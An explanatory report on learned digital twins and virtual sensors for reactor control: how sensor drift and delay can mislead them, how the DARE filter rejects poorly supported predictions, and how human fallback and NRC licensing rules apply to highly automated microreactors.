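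*Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned digital twin that estimates temperatures at locations without sensors. The twin models a test rig with three coolant loops and electric heaters in place of a nuclear core. The rig has temperature sensors at 12 of the modelled locations and none at the other five, which include the fluid inside the heat exchangers. The twin first estimates each missing temperature from neighbouring locations, then refines the estimate with a learned model of how heat moves around the loops.

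In simulated events that the twin had not seen in training, its average error at the five places was 0.91°C after 60 seconds and 2.18°C after 300 seconds. These errors are small, given that the rig's loop thermocouples are accurate only to about 1°C. But the real rig has no sensors at these places, so the researchers could judge only whether the twin's estimates there were physically plausible. The simulator that supplied most of the training data also diverges from the rig at high power. Developers of a virtual sensor for a reactor could reduce this problem by fitting temporary thermometers to a non-nuclear copy.

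Slow drift is harder to detect, especially when the controller uses the drifting sensor to regulate the plant. Suppose that gas enters a reactor at 400°C and leaves at 600°C at full power. The outlet thermometer drifts until it reads 20°C too low, and the controller raises the power to bring the reading back to 600°C. The gas now leaves at 620°C. If the gas flow and inlet temperature have not changed, the reactor is running at 110 percent power.

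The virtual sensor receives normal readings for flow and outlet temperature, so it estimates a normal fuel temperature, but the fuel is actually more than 20°C hotter. Neutron detectors might reveal the extra power, but plants commonly calibrate them against the heat carried away by the coolant, which they calculate from temperature readings. Calibrating the detectors with the drifted thermometer would make the two measurements agree again and leave the reactor at 110 percent power.

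*Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) argues that checking only measurement quality can miss how a sensor error affects the controller's decisions and the building itself. The study's test bed therefore keeps the building's true state separate from the sensor readings, which would be a sensible design for reactor tests too.

A late signal was correct when the sensor produced it but no longer describes the plant. If a pump slows down over 40 seconds and the temperature reading arrives 30 seconds late, the controller combines the present flow with an earlier, cooler temperature. It will probably underestimate the fuel temperature when it has to act. A time stamp on each reading would reveal a network delay, but not a sensor that responds slowly to temperature changes.

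A sensor's position can cause a similar delay. Almukhametov and colleagues note that a single temperature reading far from the heat source may not show whether the coolant is heating up or cooling down, so they also give their twin the recent rate of change. They mention delayed and corrupted signals only as a possible extension of their method.

A false signal does not reflect the plant's condition at all. A sensor may be stuck at its normal value, a technician may have swapped the connections of two sensors, or an intruder may have replaced the reading. The controller could then infer a safe fuel temperature throughout an accident.

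*Cyber threat assessment of machine learning driven autonomous control systems* describes tests of two versions of an autonomous control system built from learned digital twins, and reports that neither was inherently more secure against attacks on its training data or live readings. The two-twin check on remote data has a related weakness, because a twin trained on wrong data may not flag a wrong reading as unusual.

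Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, measured how much one faulty sensor can degrade a learned model's predictions. They applied ten kinds of fault, including constant offsets, drift, noise and stuck readings, to six types of model. Their nine data sets cover subjects such as batteries, air quality and a simulated chemical plant, but not reactors. With at least one combination of fault and severity, every model did worse than a rule that always predicts the average of the training data.

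Brandt and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor can give misleading readings within the valid range, which an alarm for impossible values would miss. They also tried three ways of making one of the models more robust. These helped when sensors failed, but each made the model less accurate when all the sensors worked. The ten faults do not include delayed signals.

### How DARE scores a prediction

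Idaho National Laboratory's DARE (Data Auditing for Reliability Evaluation) filters out unreliable predictions. It looks for similar cases in the training data and rejects a prediction that has too little support. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of DARE on a NAMAC twin for the EBR-II reactor. The twin is a neural network that predicts the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel from readings of the total coolant flow through the core and the sodium temperature in the upper plenum, the space above the core.

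DARE gives each prediction a score r:

r = Q × (K₁ + K₂ + … + K_N) / N

Q is the twin's performance on its own training data, on a scale from 0 to 1. N is the number of nearby training points that DARE consults. Each K is the weight of one of those points, from 0 for a point too far away to support the prediction to 1 for an exact match. The weight depends on the distance D between the current case and the training point:

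K = exp(−2D), where D = √( Σ Δⱼ² / βⱼ ) and βⱼ = xⱼ² / (ln L)²

Δⱼ is the difference between the two cases in quantity j, such as the plenum temperature. The sum runs over all the quantities that DARE compares, and βⱼ puts their different units on a common scale. Engineers choose the interpolation length, xⱼ, to set how far from a training point they will trust the twin. L is the weight that remains at half that length, and is 0.2 by default.

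If the cases differ in only one quantity, by an amount d, the formula simplifies to K = 0.2^(2d/x). Suppose the three nearest training points match the current flow and predicted fuel temperature exactly, but their plenum temperatures are 1, 2 and 4°C lower:

| Difference in plenum temperature | Weight if x is 20°C | Weight if x is 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 2°C | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 4°C | 0.53 | 0.08 |
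| Average of the three | 0.70 | 0.29 |

With Q set to 1 and a pass mark of 0.5, DARE accepts this prediction under the wider setting and rejects it under the narrower one. If the sensor drifts another 6°C upward and no other training points are closer to the new reading, the differences grow to 7, 8 and 10°C. The average weight then falls to 0.27 even under the wider setting, so DARE rejects the prediction.

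The pass mark of 0.5 is stricter than Shorthill and colleagues describe. They say this score means the case lies within half the interpolation length of its neighbours on average, but their formula gives a point at that distance a weight of only 0.2. A weight of 0.5 requires a distance of about 22 percent of the length, or 4.3°C when x is 20°C.

DARE compares both the twin's inputs and its prediction with the training data. The training data include readings similar to a plenum temperature of 520°C with a flow of 350 kilograms per second. But if the twin predicted a fuel temperature of 690°C from those readings, the score would still be zero, because the training data contain nothing like that combination of inputs and prediction.

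### Results for three sets of pump failures

Shorthill and colleagues took their data from a simulation of EBR-II that its developers had compared with experiments. In each event, one of the two pumps slowed down over 20 to 80 seconds while the other sped up to compensate. They trained the twin on 125 of these events, in which peak fuel temperature ranged from 606 to 698°C.

The team then tested DARE on three new sets of 255 events each. The first set covered the same temperatures as the training data. The second included worse pump failures, with fuel as hot as 728°C. The third contained milder failures that never heated the fuel above 630°C. Each event had 2,000 time steps, so each set had 510,000 predictions.

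A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 10°C of the simulated fuel temperature. DARE ran with the wider setting, with interpolation lengths of 20°C for both temperatures and 20 kilograms per second for flow. It used three neighbours for each prediction, and the team set Q to 1 so that the score depended only on the nearby data.

| Test set | Correct without DARE | Accepted by DARE | Correct predictions that DARE rejected | Wrong predictions that DARE accepted |
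|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training data | 84% | 75% | 11% | 0 |
| Hotter | 79% | 32% | 60% | 0 |
| Colder | 76% | 41% | 46% | 0 |

The first two columns are shares of all predictions in the set, and the third is a share of the correct ones. For the hotter set, Shorthill and colleagues give 68.4 percent in the third column instead of 60 percent. They counted every rejected prediction as correct, although another of their tables shows that 108,590 predictions in this set were wrong. The results for the colder set are also inconsistent, because the counts include 121,195 wrong predictions but the summary shows a perfect score for the unfiltered twin. If the summary is right, DARE rejected 59 percent of the correct predictions in the colder set.

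The zeros in the last column are partly a result of how DARE works. DARE accepts a prediction only if it is close to the fuel temperatures that the simulator produced for nearly identical readings. The test data came from the same simulator, so an accepted prediction was unlikely to be more than 10°C wrong. The filter could do worse in a reactor that behaves differently from the simulation.

The zero counts of wrong acceptances are also weaker evidence than 510,000 predictions would suggest, because consecutive moments in the same event are very similar. If each event counts as one trial, 255 events without a wrong acceptance give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1.2 percent of such events would produce one. This bound applies only to pump failures like those simulated.

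Shorthill and colleagues also tested slightly larger interpolation lengths, 26.8 kilograms per second for flow and 22.8°C for the plenum, which had worked best on the training data. With these lengths, DARE accepted about 500 wrong predictions in the first test set, although their table gives an error rate of 0.02, which would mean roughly 8,000. They recommend choosing lengths a little shorter than the apparent optimum.

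Shorter lengths reject more correct predictions. In one event similar to the training data, the 20-unit setting rejected 9.8 percent of correct predictions, and a 5-unit setting rejected 31.5 percent. In one hotter event, the two settings rejected 92.3 and 98 percent.

Shorthill and colleagues call r an "instantaneous success rate" and define it as the probability that the prediction is correct. Their results do not fit that definition, because about 69 percent of the predictions in the hotter set that scored below 0.5 were correct. A low score means that the training data offer little support for the prediction, which may still be correct. A risk analyst who used r as a probability would judge the twin much less reliable in unfamiliar conditions than it was in these tests.

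Shorthill and colleagues argue that the rejections are justified because a prediction without supporting data may be correct only by coincidence. This is a good reason for caution with a network that learned only from examples. They accept that DARE would be too restrictive for a model trained to obey physical equations, which may still work outside its training data.

### What happened when the thermometer drifted

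In two further tests, Shorthill and colleagues made the plenum thermometer drift upward by 0.1°C per second. In the first, with the reactor running steadily, the twin's estimate of fuel temperature rose with the false reading, although the real fuel temperature had not changed. DARE's score fell as the reading moved away from the training data, and DARE rejected every prediction that was off by more than 10°C.

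In the second test, the drift began at the start of a pump failure. By the end of the 200 seconds, the thermometer read 20°C too high. Of the 2,001 predictions, 1,310 were wrong, and DARE rejected all of the wrong ones. It accepted 315 of the 691 correct predictions and rejected the other 376.

These results show that DARE can catch a sensor error even when each reading is within its normal range. The training data on pump failures include hot plenums and full flow, but rarely together. DARE would probably also react to the slowly drifting control rod that NAMAC might misdiagnose as a weak pump, since that too would heat the plenum at full flow.

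DARE could not identify the cause, however. A real temperature rise and a thermometer that reads too high would give the twin the same inputs, so the score would fall equally in both cases. The right response would be to reduce power in the first case and replace the thermometer in the second.

Both tests also made the thermometer read too high, which is the safer direction of drift. This error makes the fuel seem hotter than it is and may cause an unnecessary shutdown, whereas a low reading could hide overheating. During a pump failure, a low reading might also resemble an earlier moment or a milder failure in the training data, and DARE could accept it.

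The training data allow a rough estimate of the size of such an error. The plenum temperature varied by 81°C in those data and the fuel temperature by 92°C, so if the twin relied mainly on the plenum reading, a thermometer that read 15°C too low would make its fuel estimate about 17°C too low. Shorthill and colleagues would count that as a wrong prediction.

The drift is also unrealistically fast, since 0.1°C per second is 360°C an hour. DARE scores each moment separately, so a 4°C error gets the same score whether it took a minute or a year to develop. But the error reaches 4°C in 40 seconds at the tested rate, while a sensor that drifts by half a degree a month would take eight months, and the controller could be acting on slightly wrong fuel temperatures all that time.

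A control loop might prevent DARE from detecting a false reading at all. In both tests, the false reading could diverge from the true one, but in the gas-cooled example, the controller raises the power until the reading returns to 600°C. The flow, the outlet temperature and the inferred fuel temperature would then match the training data, and DARE would give the prediction a high score while the reactor ran at 110 percent power.

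### Unfamiliar plants and familiar readings

DARE measures familiarity only in the quantities it compares. The blocked coolant channel would put the plant in an unanticipated state but hardly change the total flow or the plenum temperature. Those readings would look familiar, so the twin's prediction could get a high score even though the hottest fuel was far hotter than predicted.

Engineers could add more inputs, but each new one makes the training data sparser. Covering every combination of five values per input takes 25 simulations for two inputs and almost 10 million for ten. Shorthill and colleagues leave large numbers of inputs for later work. They also suggest using DARE before a reactor starts up. The interpolation length shows how closely spaced the training cases need to be, so developers and regulators can look for gaps in the data.

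Another option is to watch for prediction errors. The review *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) warns that this method may react late, especially to gradual drift, because the error may grow only after conditions have changed. For peak fuel temperature, no one can calculate the error because no one measures the true value.

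Some developers let the digital twin adapt to a changing plant. *A digital twin framework for generation-IV reactors* describes a simulated salt-cooled reactor whose twin updates itself after a sudden fault in the steam generator. The twin tracked the altered plant, but the plant still exceeded one temperature limit at times. The twin also displays its confidence, based on the spread among many parallel estimates, which is useful as long as they do not all depend on the same bad sensor. Adaptation also carries a risk, because if a thermometer drifts, the twin would adjust to the error as if the plant had changed.

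Tests on real reactors would help separate these cases, and a few studies have started to use reactor data. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025) uses data from four radiation detectors at PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (2026) uses measurements from SAFARI-1, a research reactor in South Africa. In both studies, the software is trained to find unusual patterns without labelled examples of each fault. This is practical because a modern reactor may produce as many as 2,000 signals, and no one can list everything that might go wrong with them. However, both studies address monitoring, and a controller needs more information than the presence of an unusual pattern to choose an action.

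### Checks that fail for different reasons

A designer could combine DARE with checks that do not depend on the training data. A heat balance compares the power measured by neutron detectors with the heat carried away by the coolant. It would detect the reactor running at 110 percent, unless someone had calibrated the detectors against the faulty thermometer. A second thermometer of a different type would help detect drift, since the two are unlikely to drift by the same amount. The protection system should have its own sensors, so that one bad reading cannot affect both it and the controller.

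*GURU* follows a related principle, in which learned models speed up the search and rank the options, but the final decision is based on validated physics models. This protects well against a learned model's mistakes but much less well against a faulty sensor, because a correct physics model will still calculate the wrong fuel temperature from the wrong plenum temperature.

Each additional check also produces false alarms, and the controller needs a safe action to take when a prediction is rejected. Shorthill and colleagues send rejected predictions to "auxiliary functions", which could be conventional software, but they do not specify what these would do. In the hotter pump failures, DARE rejected about two-thirds of all predictions, so the unspecified functions would have had to manage most of the accident.

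## When a person is expected to take over

A developer could give those functions to a person, who might be at the reactor, working remotely from another city, or need to fly to the site. Proposals for microreactors include five arrangements, and one plant could combine several.

| Arrangement | What people can do | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator on site | Use the controls, read local gauges and make simple repairs within minutes | Inattention, or a fault that develops too fast for anyone |
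| A remote operator | Send the commands that the system permits | A lost link or a false reading |
| One operator for several reactors | Help one reactor at a time | Two reactors that need help together |
| A crew sent to the site | Inspect, repair and replace equipment | Distance and weather |
| No operator action needed for safety | Restore heat and power at their own pace | A mistake in the analysis of the reactor's passive safety |

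A plant with the last arrangement may still have operators who start the reactor, change its power and restart it after a shutdown, but its safety case does not rely on them to prevent a release of radioactive material.

### Sandia's study for the NRC

The NRC funded a study of what people would still have to do at a highly automated microreactor. In *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors*, Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat (2020) of Sandia reviewed research on automation, compared the NRC's guidance with what microreactors might need, and interviewed five experts. They considered reactors producing less than 10 megawatts of heat and did not assume a particular controller. Their findings are informed expectations rather than measurements, because they ran no experiments with operators and nobody had yet deployed a microreactor of the kind they discussed.

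Their literature review begins with supervisory control, in which a person sets a machine's goals, watches it work and steps in when necessary. The work has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a microreactor's control system might collect and analyse every reading but leave the operator to choose between two or three power levels.

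Fleming and colleagues then looked at industries that already run equipment from a distance. Enel Green Power, in Chile, has 17 operators and 18 on-site engineers for 36 power plants across 2,500 kilometres of grid, and uses several communication channels in case one fails. The comparison with renewable energy somewhat understates the risk, because a wind turbine, unlike a reactor, produces no decay heat after it stops. In cars and aircraft, a person often has to follow events continuously even while software steers. A microreactor could probably be run like a wind farm on most days, but would probably need that continuous attention in a serious emergency.

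The review found little on how operators of wind and solar farms work with their control systems. Much of the research on electricity grids began with studies of experienced operators at work, but there were no microreactor operators to study.

In November 2019, the team interviewed three people from the NRC, the leader of a microreactor project at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a researcher at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. The experts generally expected designs to become more autonomous. They also thought rules based on large reactors might be too prescriptive for microreactors. They disagreed about whether an emergency would require an immediate human response.

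The Los Alamos expert imagined giving the operator little more than a dial for power output and, for reactors on Earth, a way to shut down. This confidence came partly from Kilopower, the space-reactor project that produced KRUSTY. Its engineers turned off all the active cooling without shutting the reactor down, and the reactor's temperature still fell because enough heat leaked away. The expert acknowledged that removing heat gets harder when a reactor produces megawatts, so the Kilopower test is weak evidence for larger reactors, such as one that heats a town.

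The EPRI researcher considered human monitoring redundant in an autonomous plant and pointed out that today's operators already work at a distance from the reactor, behind shielding. The NRC staff worried less about reactor physics than about software and moving parts. They questioned how far anyone could trust active components under computer control "without human backstop".

Five people are a very small sample, but their disagreement is informative. The Los Alamos expert mostly discussed the core, while the NRC staff also considered the equipment attached to it. The NRC staff seem to have been right to worry about that equipment, because MARVEL's engines could have damaged the coolant boundary after a successful shutdown.

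### Losing track of the plant

Fleming and colleagues identify loss of situation awareness as a central hazard. Situation awareness consists of noticing what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. An operator might notice that the gas leaving a reactor is getting hotter, understand that a fan has failed, and anticipate an automatic shutdown in half an hour. Someone who has only noticed the temperature may choose the wrong remedy.

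More reliable automation can make takeovers harder. The engineer Mica Endsley calls this the automation conundrum. As a system becomes more reliable, its operators become less aware of what it is doing and less able to take over when it fails. They also get less practice. As an invented example, suppose that a controller needs human help once every five years and that five crews take turns watching it. Each crew would handle a real takeover about once every 25 years. If the same crews watched ten such reactors, each would handle one about every two and a half years, which is a reason besides cost to use central control rooms. Simulator training can provide more practice, but only for faults that the trainers thought of.

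Too much or too little trust is a related hazard. Operators may stop checking a controller they have watched succeed for years, or ignore a real alarm after seeing many false ones. DARE, the filter that rejects doubtful predictions, rejected most of the correct predictions in the hotter pump failures. If each rejection produced an alert, an operator might soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

People may also be unsure what their job is. Fleming and colleagues found no clear account of how microreactor developers would use automation, and even less detail about what people would do. They describe NuScale's 2019 plan to have six licensed operators for 12 small modular reactors. The three senior operators would also cover the jobs of shift manager, control room supervisor and technical adviser. This may work on an ordinary day, but an emergency could require all of those jobs at once.

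Ramuhalli and Cetiner warned that the chance for a person to step in can also shrink as autonomy grows. When NAMAC recommends the wrong pump speed, an operator can reject the recommendation before the pump changes speed. If a similar system acted by itself, the operator would first learn of the mistake from its effects and would then have to reverse them.

Designers can preserve some of that chance by limiting how fast the controller may change power. If the limit is 1 percent of full power a minute, a mistaken increase from 60 to 100 percent takes at least 40 minutes, which gives an attentive operator time to intervene. The limit doesn't help when the controller's mistake is failing to act.

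*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the operator as well as the plant. The software estimates the operator's workload and awareness, and requires human approval for any suggested action whose estimated risk is too high. A team at Tsinghua University tested it on a control-room simulator for a gas-cooled reactor. It is designed for a staffed digital control room, and part of its risk estimate comes from a large language model, so a reviewer would have to assess that model too.

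### Dividing the work

Engineers usually divide a plant's work between people and machines through function allocation, which means listing everything the plant has to do and assigning each item to whichever does it better. Fleming and colleagues cite criticism that this method can miss hazards that appear only when the plant is running. For instance, a computer may be better than a person at watching 200 temperatures, but giving it the whole job can leave the operator unprepared to take over.

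They recommend using STPA as well, because it can begin before engineers have a finished design. Once the analysts know how an operator's command could become unsafe, the designers choose a level of automation for that task, check whether it creates new hazards, and repeat the process. Requirements for the operator's screen come last, because the designers must first decide what the operator has to do.

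This order is sensible because a developer who starts with a target of zero staff will be tempted to leave people the tasks the software cannot do, which are likely to be the hardest ones.

Fleming and colleagues left an STPA of microreactor automation to future work. Idaho's later STPA of MARVEL included an operator's command to stop an engine, but MARVEL has no autonomous controller from which a person could take over. A simple illustration, with invented details, is the command "take control from the automatic system":

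- The operator never gives the command, because a false reading makes the cooling look healthy.
- The operator gives it while the controller is handling a fault correctly, and interrupts the cooldown.
- The operator gives it after the core has become too hot for the planned remedy.
- The operator hands control back too early, while the controller's model still assumes undamaged equipment.

The command might also fail to take effect. The operator could then believe the software was still in charge of cooling when it had stopped controlling the pump and was waiting for instructions.

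### Is there enough time?

Human fallback can work only if

time available > time to detect + time to understand + time to reach + time to act

The time available starts when the fault begins, not when the alarm sounds, and ends when harm can no longer be avoided. "Reach" means travel for a crew and a working connection for a remote operator. "Act" includes the time the plant takes to respond.

The numbers below are invented. In the first case, one of two cooling fans fails in a gas-cooled reactor, and a remote operator has 40 minutes to halve the power before the protection system shuts the reactor down and the town loses its heat. In the second, debris blocks part of the air path that removes decay heat, and a crew has 36 hours to clear it before the coolant boundary overheats.

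| Step | Remote operator | Travelling crew |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Understand | 12 minutes | 3 hours |
| Reach | 1 minute | 12 hours |
| Act | 8 minutes | 6 hours |
| Total | 25 minutes | 22 hours |
| Time available | 40 minutes | 36 hours |
| Margin | 15 minutes | 14 hours |

Both cases pass, but the margins are smaller than they look. If the communication link drops for 20 minutes, the remote operator needs 45 minutes, which is too long. A false temperature reading could also keep the operator from noticing a problem for 20 minutes.

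The operator might also be busy with another reactor. Suppose one person watches ten reactors, and each needs half an hour of attention every ten days, at random times. During any one problem, there is about a 2 percent chance that another reactor also needs help, or roughly seven overlaps a year. Most would be harmless, since most problems can wait. But a storm, a grid failure or a bad software update could affect all ten reactors at once, and the operator would reach the last one too late.

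Travel delays are the main weakness of relying on a crew. If a storm grounds aircraft for a day, the crew will take 46 hours to arrive instead of 22. The same storm may also have caused the fault by blowing debris into the air path, so designers cannot treat the fault and the delay as independent. They should test the arrangement against travel conditions in the worst week of winter, not average ones.

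Even a dependable crew will sometimes arrive too late if it serves a large fleet. If each of 500 reactors needs an urgent visit once in 100 years, crews will make five such visits a year. If one visit in 20 is too late, a crew will arrive too late about once every four years.

### Where real times come from

Published studies give figures for some parts of this sum. Fleming and colleagues took theirs from FLEX, the guidance that the US nuclear industry wrote after the Fukushima accident. For planning at conventional plants, FLEX assumes that extra staff begin to arrive within 6 hours, that people have on-site backup equipment working by about 8 hours, and that off-site equipment takes at least 24 hours to arrive. Fleming and colleagues warn that help could take considerably longer to reach a remote microreactor.

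They report developers' claims about how much time would be available at small modular reactors, which are larger than microreactors. The mPower design would need no operator for at least 72 hours after the accidents it was designed for, and could go 14 days without mains or backup AC power. Westinghouse's design could remain safely shut down for seven days before it needed more water. A crew could reach almost any town in seven days, but a microreactor developer would have to show that its own reactor allows a similar amount of time.

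Fleming and colleagues used these times to sort reactors by when their passive safety would need help:

- **Generally never.** The surrounding air can always absorb the leftover heat, for example.
- **After about a day.** A crew can bring equipment from elsewhere.
- **After a few hours.** People have to be on the site or very close, with the equipment already there.
- **Almost immediately.** Trained operators have to be beside the equipment, and the action has to be simple.

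An unstaffed site could rely on a visiting crew only if it can go about a day without help, and some sites would have to go longer. The scheme covers work done at the site, so it does not clearly apply to a remote operator, who may be able to send a command within seconds but cannot clear a blocked air path.

Fleming and colleagues also note that tasks tend to become more complex when there is more time for them. A crew that arrives a day later may have to install unfamiliar equipment on a damaged plant. People can follow a written procedure for a fault they have trained for, but they have to reason through a new fault, which usually takes longer. The crew may therefore spend much of its "understand" time after it arrives.

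The human part of the sum has the least evidence behind it. None of these figures measures how long a remote operator takes to notice and understand a fault in a microreactor. The simulator experiments that Idaho's researchers planned could measure this. For conventional plants, Kolaczkowski, Forester and colleagues (2007) gave the NRC criteria for judging whether operators' manual actions after a fire are feasible and reliable. By contrast, Alivisatos, in *Evaluating Remote Operations for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control*, describes guidelines for remote nuclear control rooms as scarce and largely unproven.

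### Rules that assume an operator on site

The licensing rules that Belles and Muhlheim examined in 2018 assume that people are always present. The main ones are in 10 CFR 50.54, the part of the federal regulations that sets conditions for reactor licences:

- A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other operators on every shift.
- A licensed operator has to be at the controls at all times, and a senior operator has to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running.
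- A senior operator has to be on site whenever there is fuel in the reactor. A microreactor that arrives from the factory with its fuel inside would need one from the day of delivery.
- Only licensed operators may use the controls. Nobody may use other equipment that could change the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls.

A hypothetical example shows why developers object to minimum shift sizes. Covering every hour of the year takes about five crews, so a minimum shift of four means 20 licensed operators. At $200,000 each, they cost $4 million a year. That adds about $100 to the cost of each megawatt-hour from a 5 MWe reactor running 90 percent of the time, while the same 20 operators would add about 50 cents at a 1,000 MWe reactor.

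The consent rule creates a different problem. A town's heating company can raise the reactor's power by drawing more heat, without touching the controls, so it would need an operator's consent first. An autonomous controller that follows demand might make such changes all day. Belles and Muhlheim thought developers would have to show large safety margins for changes in reactivity and power, and that the meaning of "knowledge and consent" needed detailed study.

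Emergency guidance recommends even more people: 10 on site, another 11 within 30 minutes and 15 more within an hour, not counting security and some other staff. No remote town could supply them. The underlying rule requires only "adequate" staffing, so a developer could argue for fewer.

A developer could also ask for an exemption from the minimum shift staffing requirement. Persensky, Szabo and colleagues wrote the NRC's guidance on such requests in 2005. NuScale planned to seek an exemption, arguing that its reactors were simple, passively safe and could go a long time without help. NRC staff told Sandia's interviewers that NuScale had to show in validation exercises that a smaller crew could run the plant. Belles and Muhlheim thought that microreactor developers could reduce their crews in a similar way, but that eliminating the staff entirely would be harder.

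### Ground rules for remote operation

The NRC has also considered how regulation might accommodate remote operators. *Architecture Design for Remote Operation of Microreactors*, a poster from Idaho by Culler, Stevens and colleagues (2024), lists 11 NRC "ground rules". A presentation from Idaho National Laboratory calls them key findings of an NRC report on whether regulating remote operation is feasible. They are not binding regulations.

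Several items on the list concern people taking over from the automation. A remote operator's responsibilities should depend on the level of automation, the acceptable risk and the time available, which is similar to the time test above. Remote operators would still need licences and training. The list also describes an on-site or nearby crew as "unavoidable for planned and emergency operations". That would rule out leaving a reactor entirely to a distant control room, although the crew could be nearby without sitting at the controls.

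Another ground rule is that "minimal risk conditions" are essential, though the poster does not define the phrase. In the self-driving car industry, it means a stable, stopped state that a car can reach when it cannot continue its trip, such as being parked on the hard shoulder. A reactor has no exact equivalent, because decay heat continues after a shutdown and the town may need the reactor's heat. The designers would have to choose a state for each season and show that the reactor can reach it without the remote operator, since the reactor may need to enter that state because the link to the operator has been lost.

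### Part 53 and the proposed Part 57

The NRC has since written new rules that fit small reactors better. Part 53, an optional licensing route for advanced reactors of any type, appeared in the Federal Register on 30 March 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) set 29 April as the effective date for Part 53.

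Part 53 relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, explains that these assessments are central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under the new rule, whereas under the older rules they mostly supplement other analyses. If a developer's safety case depends on a remote operator, its risk assessment will need a probability that the operator fails, and that estimate will rest mostly on judgement because there is so little experience to draw on.

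Part 57 is a separate proposal for smaller reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in the Federal Register on 1 May as *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and the public had until 15 June to comment.

Part 57 was probably still a proposal at the start of October. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC described a different rule as "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" since the executive order behind Part 57. The agency evidently did not count Part 53, which Congress had set in motion earlier, but it would be odd for it to leave out Part 57 if that rule were final.

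According to a summary in the National Law Review, a reactor must meet two main conditions to qualify under the proposal. It may contain at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, and an accident must not give anyone at the site boundary a dose above 1 rem, which is what an average American receives in about 20 months. The proposal sets no emergency planning zone around the plant.

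It then divides plants into two kinds. An operator-dependent plant needs operators and senior operators with individual NRC licences. An operator-independent plant stays within the dose limit without any operator action, and could use operators who hold a general licence, which covers everyone who meets the rule's conditions without the NRC licensing each person. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, the proposal could also allow remote and autonomous operation and let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

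The result depends heavily on which accident the developer analyses. The proposal allows either a "maximum hypothetical accident", which is meant to be worse than anything likely to happen, or a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic assumptions. For example, Patterson's worst case for MARVEL, a reactor of only 85 kilowatts, assumed a dose of 2.65 rem at 6 kilometres, which is more than the proposed limit. The Department of Energy is responsible for authorising MARVEL, so Part 57 would not apply to it, and the assumed accident was extremely improbable. But if MARVEL did need to meet the limit, its developers would have to show either that the real dose would be much smaller or that the accident was not credible.

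The distinction between the two kinds of plant depends on what happens if the operators do nothing, which in STPA terms is a missing command. A plant could pass that test and still be vulnerable to a harmful command from an operator, an intruder or an autonomous controller. Reviewers would need to check for both missing and harmful commands, especially if the plant also qualifies for less demanding operator licensing.

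### Should safety depend on an operator?

People are unreliable as the last safeguard against rare events, which is a good reason not to depend on them in the safety case. A remote operator may be inattentive, out of practice or looking at a false reading. If the reactor can cool itself without human action, none of these problems can cause a meltdown, and neither can a lost communications link or a grounded aircraft.

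Physical behaviour is also easier to test than human behaviour. Engineers can switch off a reactor's cooling under controlled conditions and measure what happens, as the Kilopower team did, but they cannot test how every future operator will respond on a night shift after ten uneventful years.

Supporters add that eligible reactors would be simple and contain little radioactive material to release. Jeremy Bowen, who leads the NRC's new Office of Advanced Reactors, told Power Magazine that their risk is closer to that of today's research and test reactors. The NRC and industry expect Part 57 to save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, mainly because developers would need fewer exemptions and the agency could simplify its reviews. These savings are a reason to support the rule, but not evidence that a particular reactor can operate without an operator.

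The main argument for keeping an operator in the safety case is that passive safety can fail. Fleming and colleagues point out that natural circulation depends on small pressure differences, so a modest loss of cooling at one end could stop the flow. An earthquake might cause such a loss by knocking cooling fins off a heat exchanger. Passive systems are very reliable against faults inside the plant, but their behaviour after damage from outside is harder to predict. A person at the site could see the missing fins, while a remote operator might see only a slow rise in temperature.

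Operators also do useful work that no safety case lists. They notice odd noises, inspect equipment, keep records and question readings that look too steady. Once the safety case no longer depends on operators, the owner has less reason to pay for training, spare parts or a crew on call, so the plant may gradually lose its human fallback without anyone deciding to remove it.

The dose limit also does not cover a town's loss of heat, which people could sometimes prevent or shorten. In 2019, NRC staff raised the question of how far to trust software that moves active equipment without a person as backup, and the limit does not answer that either.

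The arguments for removing the operator are stronger when the aim is to prevent a large release of radiation, provided that the developer has tested the passive cooling at a realistic scale and with some of it damaged. A safety case that depends on a distant person acting within 40 minutes is fragile. But even if the safety case doesn't rely on an operator, the licence can still require the owner to maintain a human fallback. For example, the NRC could make the owner demonstrate once a year, in winter, that a crew can reach the reactor, inspect its cooling and shut it down by hand. The flights and wages for this would cost far less than employing 20 licensed operators.
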